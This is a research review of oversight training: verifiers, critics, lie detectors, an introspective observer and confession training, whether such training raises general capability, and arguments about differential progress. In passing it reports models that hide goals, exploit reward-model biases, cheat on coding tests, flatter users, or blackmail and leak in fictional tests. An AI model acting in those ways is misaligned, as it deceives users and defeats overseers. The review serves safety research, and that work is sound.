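
### When a verifier's rewards stop helping

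A verifier that succeeds on one task won't necessarily be useful for training on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) had models that accept images write four answers to each question. A Gemini model with no special training as a verifier scored the answers. Lin then used direct preference optimization to train each answering model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 65.4% to 75.0% on the questions it trained on and from 65.0% to 73.0% on new ones.

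On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, Lin tested six pairings of three generators with two verifiers. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on 200 new ones. Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because a developer who checked only the training questions would see an improvement. The fall could be due to chance, since a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points and all six pairings used the same questions. The evidence is stronger that the verifiers helped far less here than on new MathVista questions, where accuracy rose by 8 points.

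Wrong verdicts were only part of the problem. Even when Lin used the answer key to choose the better answers, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on new ones, so most of what the models learned didn't carry over.

Lin separates the two causes by comparing the directions in which training would move the model's weights. The first angle is between the update from the verifier's preferences and the update from correct preferences on the same questions. The second is between that correct update and the one that would help on new questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small enough step in the verifier's direction is certain to improve Lin's training objective on new questions. If they add up to more, it may or may not. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVista, the angles were about 40° and 39°. For one pairing on MMMU, the second angle alone was about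 72°, so improvement was certain only if the first was below about 18°.

Some of those mistakes are especially harmful. At the start of training, preferring a wrong answer to a right one produces the exact opposite of the correct update. If a verifier reverses 30% of otherwise similar pairs, the wrong updates cancel an equal number of right ones and only 40% of the useful signal remains. Lin therefore kept only the pairs in which the verifier gave the preferred answer a confidence of at least 0.9. On new MMMU questions, this beat unfiltered training in all six pairings and turned the average loss of 1.4 points into a gain of 1.0. Selecting pairs by the difference between their two scores didn't have the same effect, because the difference can be large when one answer is terrible and the preferred answer is also wrong.

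## Training an overseer while holding its other abilities fixed

To limit direct transfer, a developer can choose an oversight task that involves little problem solving, or add something to the training that keeps the model's other behaviour from changing. A 2026 study did both.

### Correctness and conduct

Most of the overseers described so far judge correctness, such as whether a price, a proof or a program is right. Others judge conduct, such as whether a model lied, cheated on a test or flattered its user. This difference matters for transfer because correctness labels come from an answer key or an expert and so carry information about the problem, while conduct labels can come entirely from the model's own behaviour.

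Suppose a model answers that the coat costs 80 euros, both when asked neutrally and when a user pushes for a different price. The answer is wrong, but the model hasn't lied, so an overseer is rewarded for calling it truthful. A model that answers 75 when asked neutrally and 80 under pressure has lied. The overseer can't learn from the label in either case which price is right. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe when it refuses requests. Descriptions were rewarded when they matched what the model did. A second model that read the descriptions then predicted refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%.

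Conduct training can work better when its labels contradict the answer key. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained copies of GPT-4.1 to say whether their own previous answer was true, using hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time. Such training normally makes GPT-4.1 more honest about other things too. On these questions, that effect mostly disappeared when the labels matched the answer key. Much of it returned when they matched GPT-4.1's usual wrong answer, although false labels can't have taught the model many facts.

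Learning to oversee conduct should therefore improve problem solving less than learning to oversee correctness. It could still help somewhat, because an overseer has to understand code to tell whether an agent cheated on a coding test, and it may have to solve a problem to predict what a model will answer. Reinforcement learning on conduct might also bring out latent reasoning ability, as coin-toss rewards did.

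Some conduct training barely carries over even to other kinds of conduct. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies. They trained on half the kinds of lie, tested on the other half, and measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

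AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the untrained models with a good prompt. These detectors gave a one-letter answer without reasoning, and *Critic-CoT* found that bare labels don't improve problem solving either, so richer training might generalize further. In the study by Li and colleagues, richer training did generalize further, but only from admitting factual errors to admitting hidden goals. Both of these concern the model's conduct rather than its capabilities.

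### An observer inside the assistant

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior. Markers divide a chat model's text into turns for roles such as user and assistant. The researchers added two roles, one for questions about the assistant and an observer that answers them. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers. The assistant never sees what the observer writes.

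The training had two stages:

1. **SFT on about 45,000 examples.** Half the questions asked what the assistant would do with a prompt. The other half asked about an answer that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and the model answers.
2. **Reinforcement learning for 193 steps.** The observer reasoned before predicting, for example, how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if the prompt changed. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted frequency and y the measured one. Predicting 50% when the true figure is 20% earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

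During both stages, the researchers alternated this training with on-policy distillation to keep the assistant as it was. They followed a recipe from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. The model being trained answers ordinary prompts, and the original model calculates how probable it would have found each token. The penalty for a token is

penalty = log(trained model's probability) − log(original model's probability)

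If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.25, the penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The penalty averaged over the trained model's answers is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

The researchers tested the observer on flattery, lies told in a harmful context, cheating on coding tests, false statements (such as claiming to be human), and estimates that shift when something irrelevant depends on them. None of these tests resembled the training data.

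| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| External monitor (GLM-5.3, a larger model) | 0.828 |
| Decoder that reads the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

These scores use the probabilities each method gives to the possible answers without reasoning. When the methods reasoned before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822, so the observer's lead over the external monitor depends on how one obtains the probabilities.

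The researchers also trained two larger models on the observer's data, which reached only 0.684 and 0.647. They take this as evidence that sharing weights with the assistant helps. But both models did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training, so the data may have suited them badly. Their scores before training would help settle this.

### Did the observer's other abilities change?

The study compares the model's scores before and after the training, in per cent:

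| Test | Before, no reasoning | After | Change | Before, with reasoning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.8 | 64.1 | −2.7 | 86.0 | 86.2 | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3 | 82.8 | +5.6 | 87.4 | 85.9 | −1.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 73.3 | −3.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | +3.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| IFEval (whole prompts) | 85.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 | 85.3 | 84.6 | −0.7 |

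Most of these changes could be chance. Each change on AIME 2025 amounts to a single question. The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, is 11 of 198 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors, and it becomes a small loss when the model reasons. The fall on MMLU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance, depending on how many questions the researchers used. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points if they used all of the roughly 12,000 questions in the test, but about 3 points if they used a sample of 500, in which case the fall could also be chance.

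Another result looks like an error. With reasoning, the share of individual IFEval instructions that the model followed rose from 89.5% to 94.5%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell slightly, to 84.6%. The model therefore failed 5.5% of instructions, and 15.4% of prompts contained at least one failure. This is possible only if prompts average at least 15.4/5.5 = 2.8 instructions, but IFEval's prompts average about 1.5.

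The scores rule out a large general gain but not a gain of a few points, which is all that verdict training produced in many of the experiments on correctness. They also don't isolate the effect of learning to observe, because the distillation was meant to prevent changes in other abilities and the researchers report no capability scores for a run without it. The version trained in the assistant's own role had no distillation during its reinforcement stage, so testing it on the same benchmarks would be an easy first step.

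The assistant changed even with distillation. On prompts from the supervised stage, its median answer shrank from 178 words to 140 in one half of the data and from 462 to 314 in the other. It also became easier to monitor by asking it about its conduct. The AUROC of this method rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost level with the observer's 0.899 on the same transcripts. One explanation the researchers consider is that the observer's skill at reporting spread to the assistant. If so, distillation didn't prevent a gain in that skill, and a developer can't assume that it would prevent one in problem solving.

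### Confession and honesty training

Other methods train the assistant itself to report its misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in 2025 to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, whether or not the model succeeded at the task. But this training still changes the weights that produce ordinary answers, and Dietz and colleagues warn that this could make those answers worse.

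Li and colleagues measured such side effects in GPT-4.1. They used supervised fine-tuning on 770 short exchanges in which the model gives an answer and then says honestly whether it was true. In half of the exchanges, the answer is false. When instructed to keep a hidden goal secret, GPT-4.1 always denied having one before the training and nearly always admitted it afterwards.

The training made no significant difference to scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 or Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. This result is more informative than the observer's in one respect, because the training did nothing to keep the model's abilities fixed. But 770 examples is a small amount of training, and the deliberately false answers might have cancelled out a small gain. The trained model also tended to answer without reasoning, which lowered its scores until the researchers told it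 to work step by step.

It did get worse at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones. On 247 such conflicts, its compliance fell from 72% to 61%, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors. Exam scores alone would not have shown this. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites similar evidence that overall scores can hide large differences between abilities.

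Li and colleagues traced the drop in compliance to practice at giving false answers. A copy trained only to report on false answers supplied by the researchers kept its compliance but was much less honest about hidden goals. In this method, the practice that lowered compliance also helped make the model more honest.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
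| A separate copy as overseer | The assistant, completely | Running a second model, which may oversee less well |
| An adapter switched on only for oversight | The assistant, completely | Extra computation or lower accuracy |
| An adapter left on | Nothing reliably | Less learning than with full training |
| A penalty for drifting from the original model | Outputs on the prompts it covers, approximately | Extra prompts and comparisons with the original |
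| On-policy distillation | Outputs on the prompts it covers, approximately | Sampling new answers and scoring them with the original |
| Narrow data | Abilities that the data doesn't affect | An overseer that may fail on new kinds of misconduct |

Li and colleagues tested how training on narrow data affected general benchmarks, and the observer study tested an adapter, a penalty and distillation together. No comparison isolates what each of the three contributed. Most other evidence about these safeguards comes from attempts to stop models from losing abilities, and it is less clear how well the safeguards would stop a model from gaining them. The teams that trained verifiers and judges of correctness generally welcomed better problem solving, so they didn't design their experiments to suppress it.

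Giving the overseer separate weights is the firmest way to keep its training from changing the assistant's abilities, though the overseer's own abilities can still grow. Li and colleagues left GPT-4.1 unchanged and had the honesty-trained copy answer questions about GPT-4.1's transcripts. On their main question, the copy's F1 score for detecting hidden goals fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the copy became easier to mislead with a cover story. A critic with separate weights can also raise a generator's scores if a developer uses it to train the generator.

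Dietz and colleagues kept the two roles in one model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that a developer can train while freezing the rest. They switched the adapter on only after the assistant had finished answering, so it couldn't affect the answer. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in a reward model and to hide that it did so. With the adapter on, the model was 96.0% accurate at identifying which of its answers exploited a bias. Reaching that accuracy required reprocessing the whole conversation with the adapter on. Reusing the assistant's stored computation took less computation but lowered accuracy to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

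An adapter doesn't guarantee that the model's other abilities stay fixed if it is left on, as it was in the observer study. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, using an adapter taught the model less about the company than full training did, and the model still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also warns that adapters sometimes do about as much damage as full training.

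A drift penalty can make the overseer better. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change if part of a prompt were missing. They minimised

loss = loss on explanations + λ × difference from the original model's answers

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced drift without removing it. With the penalty, the explanations fitted the trained model's current behaviour better than the old behaviour they had learned from; without it, the reverse was true. A λ of only 0.005 was enough to produce the benefit. Guo and colleagues measured whether answers stayed the same, not whether they were right, so the result doesn't establish what happened to general capability.

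On-policy distillation can repair damage from other training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents alone, the model's IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat mixed in, the score fell only to 79%, and distillation towards the original model then raised it to 83%. The model's score on questions about the company also rose, from 36% to 41%. In principle, distillation should limit gains as well as losses, because it penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities. But it acts directly only on the prompts it uses, so a developer who wanted to stop an overseer getting better at mathematics would have to include mathematics problems.

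The benefit may not come mainly from training on the model's own samples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had a model learn new skills from a copy of itself that could see worked examples, and found much less forgetting than with SFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a related method, but *Denser ≠ Better* found that this second method did not prevent forgetting. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the samples and the learning rate separately, and found that the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, had the clearer effect on forgetting.

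The observer's scores may also have changed so little because its supervised stage used a low learning rate. The rate was 0.00001, a tenth of what worked best for the honesty-trained assistant in the same study. Training at that rate might have left most abilities unchanged even without distillation.

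## Whether oversight skill can be separated from general capability

A developer can improve an overseer without raising its other abilities only if oversight skill is at least partly separate from them. More capable models tend to be better critics. This comparison between different models doesn't show whether training one model to oversee makes it more capable, though it is why people often doubt that oversight skill is separate.

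A strong correlation across models between solving problems and checking solutions does not by itself show that training a model to check raises its general capability. The correlation could arise because solving ability helps models check solutions, even if practice at checking adds nothing to solving. The correlation could also miss a real effect. If practice at checking added three points to any model's maths score and developers gave every model this practice, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would not reveal the gain.

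Training experiments have also produced changes that a correlation between solving and judging across models would not predict. UnifiedReward-Think became a much better judge without becoming a better solver. Several vision models became worse judges after being trained to solve problems, and the same kind of training barely improved checking in Chen and colleagues' smallest model.

### Turning many benchmarks into one capability score

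Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap between safety and capability across dozens of models. Their concern was that a developer could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. The method has three steps:

1. Test a set of models on several capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
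2. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled scores.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

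where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

Here is an invented example with four models:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Finding errors | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.84 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.76 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +1.21 | 70 | 60 |
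| D | 80 | 70 | +1.40 | 65 | 50 |

With two positively correlated capability benchmarks, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below the mean in maths and 1.26 below in knowledge, so its capability score is (−1.34 − 1.26)/√2 ≈ −1.84. The ranking for finding errors matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 80%. For resisting flattery, they add up to 18, so ρ = −80%.

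With only four models, a random ranking would reach 80% or more one time in six. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and the first principal component captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
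| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Writes good replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins people's votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
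| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The last result is unsurprising, because models score as less safe on WMDP for having a certain kind of knowledge, and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more informative, since greater capability does not by definition include flattering users.

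Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. A middling correlation is harder to interpret, because even MATH, one of the 12 benchmarks that make up the capability score, has only a 61.5% correlation with that score, slightly lower than Chatbot Arena's. A correlation of about 60% therefore doesn't establish that a benchmark measures something other than capability.

Ren and colleagues use two benchmarks, GPQA and QuALITY, to represent scalable oversight. They conclude that such benchmarks are highly open to safetywashing and that many oversight methods repackage general improvements in question answering. But both correlations are based on how well a model answers questions on its own, so they provide almost no evidence about how well it criticises someone else's answer. An oversight experiment uses the questions to test whether a judge who can't reliably answer them makes better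 decisions with a model's help.

The paper's appendix includes a closer test, HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a response contains invented information. For chat models, the correlation between HaluEval scores and capability was 89.1% on dialogue, 34.2% on summaries and 18.4% on question answering. With 26 models, the standard error would be about 20 points if the true correlation were zero, so chance could explain the last two figures but not the first. How closely skill at this kind of judging follows capability seems to depend on the material.

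How closely oversight skill appears tied to general capability also depends on the measure. The Brier score, a common way to assess a model's stated confidence, correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, while calibration error correlates at only 20.1%. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks when a model is highly accurate, so it partly measures accuracy. The choice of measure also matters for checking solutions. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers tend to give more accurate verdicts but don't have higher verifier gain on their own answers, meaning they don't benefit more from filtering them.

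### Three objections

A correlation across models doesn't identify a cause, because more capable models usually have more parameters and training data, and often better post-training. GPQA scores correlate with training compute at 77.2%, almost the same as their correlation with the capability score. To find out what oversight training does, a researcher has to hold the starting model fixed and change only the training. Ren and colleagues discuss this control for comparing safety methods, but object that researchers tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Their objection is a reason to design better benchmarks, not to infer the effects of training from correlations.

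The models are also old. They include Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen1.5, and Mixtral 8x22B has the highest capability score. None is a reasoning model of the kind that now performs best at maths and programming, so the correlations may not hold for current systems.

The third objection is that a skill can matter for safety even if it rises with capability. Lifeguards are useful, for example, even though the job depends on general swimming ability. Ren and colleagues would reply that a skill that improves as models grow will probably improve without safety research, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve. This is a reasonable argument about where to direct effort, but it holds only if the skill develops in time and developers can use it without specialised work.

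### Evidence from newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, is a real oversight task in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. More knowledgeable models were generally better overseers, as Ren and colleagues would have predicted.

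However, the connection is loose. Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 42.0% on GPQA and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on the oversight task, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.2% on GPQA but reached only 0.76.

Accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. It would be a mistake to conclude that this measure isolates an oversight skill independent of capability, because a model that calls every record safe gets a perfect score. R-Judge's official measure has the opposite weakness. It is the standard F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, calling all of them unsafe scores

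F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored less than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The study also shows that correlations from small samples of models can be misleading. The correlation between accuracy on safe records and MMLU score was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 across twenty. The correlation between accuracy on safe records and refusal or failure to carry out harmful tasks went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the larger set would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

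Other recent studies measure a model's own conduct rather than its skill as an overseer. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 in 21 models, but only −0.16 in 40 models. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safe conduct. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests responses to human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on safety.

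By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over many steps, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. It counts only attempts with a clear safe or unsafe outcome, so agents that failed to carry out the task don't affect the result. Together, these studies suggest that more capable models don't reliably behave better. Skill at judging other agents' conduct seems to follow capability more closely, though the evidence comes from only one test, R-Judge.

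### Critic scores across model generations

The clearest data on critics comes from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or depended on an earlier mistake.

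The team tested 29 models on these solutions using ProcessBench's F1 measure, which is low for a critic that accepts everything. The table compares some older and newer models, along with two that Alibaba trained specifically to score steps in a solution.

| Critic | Marking every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
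| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (trained to score steps) | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained to score steps) | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.0 | 50.8 |

At both sizes, specialised training in scoring steps made models about twice as good at finding the first error as general models of the same generation. But the next generation of general models, Qwen3, did better still, by a little at the smaller size and by a lot at the larger one.

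The specialised models had also learned a narrower skill than older tests suggested. The larger one scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the problems are easier and weaker models wrote the solutions, but 37.3 on the same task here.

Much of the improvement between generations probably comes from reasoning at length before judging. o3, which reasons first, scored three times as high at marking steps as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same month. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at low reasoning effort and 74.6 at high effort, with the same weights. Taking a majority vote among several low-effort attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

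Weak critics failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. Judging from its F1 and balanced accuracy, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues note that models better at solving very hard maths problems also tended to rank higher as critics. They suggest that checking may require some solving ability, which would explain the correlation without implying that practice at checking improves solving.

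They also offer evidence that a critic can be weaker than a solver. When the three models that wrote the solutions checked their own work, they nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Exceeding the solver's score is a weak test, though, because a critic that accepted every step would match it.

Davidson and colleagues found that model size also matters for checking facts. On their datasets, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, did no better than chance, unlike the larger versions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that as general capability increases, oversight skill generally stays flat at first, then rises at a rate that depends on the task, then levels off. If so, a study that tested only models within one of the flat ranges would find no correlation between the two, even though capability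 matters outside that range.

### Does safety research need the most capable models?

An analysis published in September 2026 examined a related claim, that progress in safety research depends on progress in capability. It used a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, to score 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 on how much each one's central result depended on capable models. There wasn't enough evidence to score 44 of them.

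| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result didn't need experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | More capable models strengthened the work, but weaker ones could establish the result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required a frontier model | 2.7% |

A score of 4 required evidence that a weaker model would not have worked, not just the use of a frontier model. The most-cited quarter of papers depended more on capable models, with 47.9% scoring 3 and 7.3% scoring 4. The share scoring 4 was highest in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, at 8.9%, which makes sense because it is hard to test safeguards with a model too weak to get around them.

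The scores are uncertain. The analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five differed by one level, and the model's score was higher in four of them. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the accuracy of the most important category is unknown. Changing the instructions to favour higher scores raised the share of 4s in a sample of 100 papers from 0% to 5%, so the conclusion that such papers are rare seems fairly robust. But the collection can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest.

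What counts as "behind the frontier" also changes over time. The share of papers that scored 1 or 2 was 88.0% before 2023 and 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models arrived. A model that was well behind the frontier in 2025 might have been the best available a few years earlier, so a paper that scores 2 can still depend on past progress in capability.

Most published experiments on oversight training use open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and would probably also score 2. They can show that direct transfer happens in models of that size, but not how large it would be in a frontier model that already checks its own reasoning.

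## What the results mean for differential progress

If oversight training does raise a frontier model's problem-solving scores by a few points, people who think safety research should not raise capabilities at all would count that against the training. People who only ask that safety research improve safety faster than capabilities might not.

### The principle and a stricter rule

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the more lenient idea, which he called differential technological development. He argued that society should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and funders, who often can't stop a risky technology but can influence which technologies arrive first, as they have done by favouring low-emission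 energy.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) states the goal for AI as a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. Its "relative progress problem" arises when work meant to make AI systems act as intended advances capabilities more than safeguards.

Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), ask safety researchers to report any effects on general capabilities alongside their safety results. As an extra precaution, they suggest that safety research should aim to avoid these "capabilities externalities" altogether. They argue that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default. One of their examples resembles training judges. Teaching a model which outputs users prefer can count as safety work, but people tend to prefer the output of more capable models, so the training may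 simply make the model better at its tasks.

A simple formula separates the two positions:

net benefit = safety gain − X × capability gain

where X is the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of capability. Suppose a researcher can choose between a project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, and another that adds 1 unit of safety and no capability. The former is better unless X is above 9, yet the strict rule always selects the latter. That looks wasteful. But nobody knows X, and researchers whose employers sell capable models have a motive to guess low. A rule that leaves no room for guessing is harder to bend.

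### The argument against critique training

Someone who accepts the strict rule could argue as follows:

1. Safety research should avoid raising general capability.
2. Training a model to critique makes it better at solving problems.
3. The resulting critic can also raise the capability of other models.
4. Developers will keep these gains because they are profitable.
5. Critics would have improved anyway as models became more capable, so the training adds little safety to set against the gains.

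If all this is true, people who want to reduce the risks from AI should work on something else.

CTRL's critic and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier both improved the generators they worked with, which is good support for the claim about other models. A developer could choose not to use a critic to improve a generator, but DeepSeek built its verifier for that purpose.

Direct transfer is less consistent. Verdict training improved Llama's maths about a third as much as solution training did. The bare step labels in *Critic-CoT*, the preferences behind UnifiedReward-Think and Li and colleagues' honesty training brought no clear gain in problem solving. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each kind of oversight training. It is strongest against verdict training with an answer key, and weakest against training an overseer to recognise lies and other misconduct.

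The claim that critics would have improved by default is partly right. Pandit and colleagues found that Alibaba's next general models outperformed the critics it had specially trained to score steps. But a better overseer for one generation of models is still useful if that generation needs overseeing. It is also unclear whether the improvement happened by default, since developers may train their newer general models to check solutions too.

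### Does a small gain matter?

One reply is that a gain in general capability matters only if it makes a particular harm more likely. LLaVA-Critic-R1 became better at answering questions about charts and videos, and it is hard to name a catastrophe that this makes more likely. A critic trained to find bugs in software is more worrying, because the same skill can be used to find security holes that attackers exploit. On this view, a developer should test an overseer for dangerous abilities and not worry about its maths scores. Guest and colleagues partly agree, since they compare progress on safeguards with progress on "potentially dangerous" capabilities, not all capabilities.

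This works for narrow gains. But Duo and colleagues trained a model to judge maths solutions and found that it also improved at programming, logic puzzles and following instructions. If that result holds up, some training in judging answers improves reasoning in general, which helps with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Better reasoning also helps with AI research, which could speed up progress in every other capability. Tests for particular dangers would miss this effect unless they also covered AI research.

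Another reply is that the gains are real but too small to matter. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed anything up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the last. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers work on safety and take no care to avoid side effects. Adding a tenth more people to capabilities research might speed it up by 3%, since progress also depends heavily on computing power. The safety researchers, who aren't trying to speed it up, should have a smaller effect, perhaps under 1%. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

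Guest and colleagues also doubt that incidental insights have much effect, since so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. But an average over all safety research is weak evidence about a particular method. Work on critique training often contains a recipe for training a better model, which most safety papers don't. RLHF was a similar exception. Guest and colleagues note that it made GPT-4 more useful, so users may have been willing to pay more for the model, which would have given OpenAI more to spend on the next one. They add that concern about AI risk was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Anyone who counts those companies among the effects of the safety movement must put its contribution to capabilities at 1% or more.

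### Would developers have done it anyway?

Christiano also argues that others would have adopted RLHF without safety researchers, and that this becomes more certain as time goes on. The same is probably true of critic training, since Critique Fine-Tuning did not come from oversight research. If developers would soon find these methods themselves, a safety researcher who publishes one only makes it available sooner.

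*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes this reply, arguing that a small early step can have large effects later because progress builds on itself. That depends on how capability grows. If it doubles every year, a one-off gain of 3% brings every later milestone forward by log₂ 1.03 ≈ 0.043 years, or about 16 days, whether the gain comes early or late.

The result is different if AI systems speed up AI research, so that the growth rate itself rises with capability. In the simplest model of this kind, the rate of progress is

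dC/dt = a × C²

where C is capability and a is a constant. Here growth runs away after a finite time, 1/(a × C), and a one-off gain of 3% removes about 2.9% of whatever time is left. With ten years left, that is about three and a half months. With one year left, it is 11 days. So the worry about early steps is sound if progress feeds on itself in this way, though even then a few per cent is a modest loss.

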